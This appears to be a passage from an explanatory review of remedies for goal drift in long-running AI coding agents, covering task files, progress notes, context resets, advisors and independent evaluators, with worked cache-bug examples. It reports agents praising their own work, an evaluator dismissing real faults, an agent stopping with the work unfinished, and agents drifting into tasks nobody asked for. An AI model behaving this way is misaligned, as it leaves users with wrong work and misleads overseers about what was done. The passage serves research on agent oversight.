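Developers' documents recommend four practices for long runs: a task file that the agent rereads, progress notes, fresh contexts for parts of the work, and an independent check at the end. Researchers have measured versions of all of these except fresh contexts, for which the evidence comes mostly from developers' accounts.

OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a run of about 25 hours in which an employee had GPT-5.3-Codex build a design tool. A task file listed the goals, non-goals, constraints and conditions for calling the work done, so that the agent would not build "something impressive but wrong". Listing non-goals rules out rival tasks in advance. Other files held the plan with checks for each stage, rules such as not expanding the scope, and a log of progress and decisions. OpenAI states that the files prevented drift, but this was one run,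 with no comparison run without them. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* also credits a plan file with helping Codex work for more than seven hours from one prompt.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of 21,120 SWE-agent runs, comes closest to measuring the effect of rereading. In one of its eight conditions, the software repeated the standard repair plan every five steps, and agents violated the plan less often and solved more issues. This fits the view that instructions influence a model less as a run goes on, but the reminder repeated a procedure, not the user's request.

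Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested progress notes in *StateHarness*. Their agent records its current problem, findings, decisions, related files and unfinished work, and the system gives it the latest notes in a short brief. On 37 chains of related bugs, Claude Sonnet 5 fixed 39.5 percent with this system and 35.1 percent without it. With the system, it also broke 23 things that had worked before, compared with 16 without it, and took about 28 percent longer. On a set of refactoring chains, completion rose from 29.4 to 35.3 percent. Those percentages match 5 and 6 out of 17, so the gain may be a single chain.

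The system also sends reminders, searches for code that a change might affect and sometimes starts a separate diagnostic session, so the notes may not be the only thing that helps. The agent also doesn't always act on its notes. In one task, it recorded that its results missed the target and that further calibration might be needed, then stopped.

Starting with a fresh context is a stronger intervention than adding notes. In an early system for building applications, Anthropic had an agent implement one feature at a time, then cleared the context and started a new agent from a handoff file. It did this partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end its work too early as its context filled up, even after compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that this tendency was gone in Opus 4.5 and that the resets had become "dead weight". A reset leaves existing errors in the files,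 as happened in the document-editing experiments.

For the final check, Anthropic uses a separate evaluator because agents tend to praise their own work. An agent working alone from a one-sentence request for a video game maker produced a game that did not respond to input. A system with a planner and an evaluator produced a playable one, at more than 20 times the cost. The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning because it would find real problems and then dismiss them. It also checked the work against the planner's 16-feature specification, so it could not have detected whether the planner had widened the user's request.

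A fresh reviewer can miss a great deal if it sees only the result. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine faults in each of 47 software designs and paired each design with a scripted conversation about it. In one conversation, the user asked for chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design specified five minutes. A reviewer running on Claude Opus found 1 of the 423 conflicts without the conversation and 416 with it. The first number is low because Farrag deliberately removed conflicts that a reader could detect from the document alone.

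The result for omitted decisions is more informative because he did not filter them this way. The reviewer found 62 percent of them without the conversation and 95 percent with it. It found nearly the same share of faults visible in the document itself either way (88.4 percent without the conversation, 87.5 percent with it). But these conversations recorded what the user wanted. A drifted agent's transcript would also contain its reasons for the new task, which might persuade the reviewer.

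That risk is the reason to use a checker that sees the request and the result but not the work in between. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that a review in a fresh session did better than repeated reviews in the session that had produced the work. According to Farrag, a later reanalysis did not settle whether a fresh-session review also does better than a single review in the original session.

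### Two remedies on the cache example

Suppose the cache agent rereads a task file containing the user's message every five steps. The first rereading comes just after step 5, when the agent has recorded the slow search as the main bottleneck. The file covers old prices but not speed, so the agent could notice the difference and add a lock at step 6. It could also reason that a faster search narrows the gap in which the collision occurs, and keep working on the search. The run ends at step 8, before the next rereading.

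The file would be more likely to bring the agent back to its task if it added, "Done when a test with one thread updating a price and another looking it up never returns the old price." Neither the agent's benchmark nor the project's single-threaded tests show this, so the agent would have no grounds to stop at step 8. The file would work less well if the agent could update the goal as it worked. If the agent wrote "current focus: slow search" at the top, each rereading would strengthen the drift.

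Now suppose the agent has no task file, but a second model checks the final code against the user's message. The check comes after step 8, so the agent still spends steps 3 to 7 on the hash table. The checker should then find that none of the changes prevents a customer from seeing an old price, and send the work back.

The checker still has to understand the fault. A weak checker might accept the hash table because it makes the collision rarer, especially if it runs the project's tests and they pass. The checker also needs to see every change the user made to the request. If the user ruled out locks halfway through the run, a checker that saw only the first message might reject a sound repair because it has no lock.

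### When a remedy does harm

A reminder can keep an agent working on a request that new findings have shown to be wrong. Suppose the agent discovers at step 2 that the cache is correct and that customers see old prices because their browsers store the page. Repeating "Fix the race condition" would then direct it to a fault that does not exist. A file that states both the symptom and the suspected cause would do less harm, and so would an instruction to report findings that conflict with the request.

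Reminding a model of its first plan can also work against the task. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) tests agents that build browser games over hours and about a thousand model calls, with several compactions. Over full runs, between 96 and 100 percent of the work served the requested game. On large tasks, one model's adherence to its first plan fell from 100 to 91.4 percent in the last quarter, but nearly all the work outside the plan still served the goal, typically because the agent had approval for additions made after it wrote the plan. A strict reminder of the first plan would have discouraged that work. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu and colleagues found that a poor plan was worse than no plan.

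Monitors can interrupt a detour that the model needs. In another Ansible run, MiniMax-M2.5 was still reading files at step 14 when LivePlan detected stagnation and the advisor told it to start editing. The advice was correct, but the agent later reversed one of the edits and submitted an incomplete patch. In a run without LivePlan, it read files until step 24 and then solved the task. Liu and colleagues blame the agent's failure to follow the advice, but the extra reading in the run without LivePlan may also have helped it understand the repair better.

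Frequent advice seems riskier. Across the three models on SWE-bench Pro, agents advised every five steps failed 44 tasks they had solved alone, compared with 11 for agents using LivePlan. Agents would have failed some of these tasks on a second attempt even without help. In one case, an agent had just found the bug when the advisor told it to keep looking.

Corrections can also take up the user's time. Nanda and colleagues note that guidance about drift sometimes makes an agent stop and ask the user what to do. This may be the right outcome when the agent is about to do work the user didn't ask for, even though it makes the agent less independent.

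### Why a successful remedy leaves the cause open

A remedy can work without reversing what caused the fault. In the record-counting experiment, an exact reminder corrected a count that the experimenter had falsified. Someone who saw only that the reminder worked might wrongly conclude that the model had lost track of the count because its context had grown.

Practical remedies also combine several treatments. A message such as "You were asked to fix the race, so stop optimising the search and return to the diagnosis in step 2" restates the request, rules out the rival task and points to a particular step. If it works, its success is consistent with every view except self-correction. A fresh context is just as ambiguous, because it both removes the agent's earlier errors and puts the request close to the current step.

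Some drifted runs would have returned to the task without a reminder. If 88 of 100 return after a reminder and 60 of 100 return without one, the reminder accounts for 28 of the returns. Even those 28 might be partly due to the interruption rather than to what the reminder said, and the only way to find out is to send a neutral message of the same length and compare the results.

A better experiment would save a run just after it drifts and continue it many times in each of six ways: unchanged, with a neutral message, with the request restated, with the model's errors removed, with one step corrected, and with the rival task ruled out. This would show which remedy works best on that run, but a strong reminder might work even if a fading request didn't cause the drift. To identify the cause, researchers would also have to produce drift in runs that are still on task by separately adding harmless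 extra text, planted errors, one wrong decision or a tempting benchmark. Arike and colleagues did part of this when they replaced the trading agents' history with filler.
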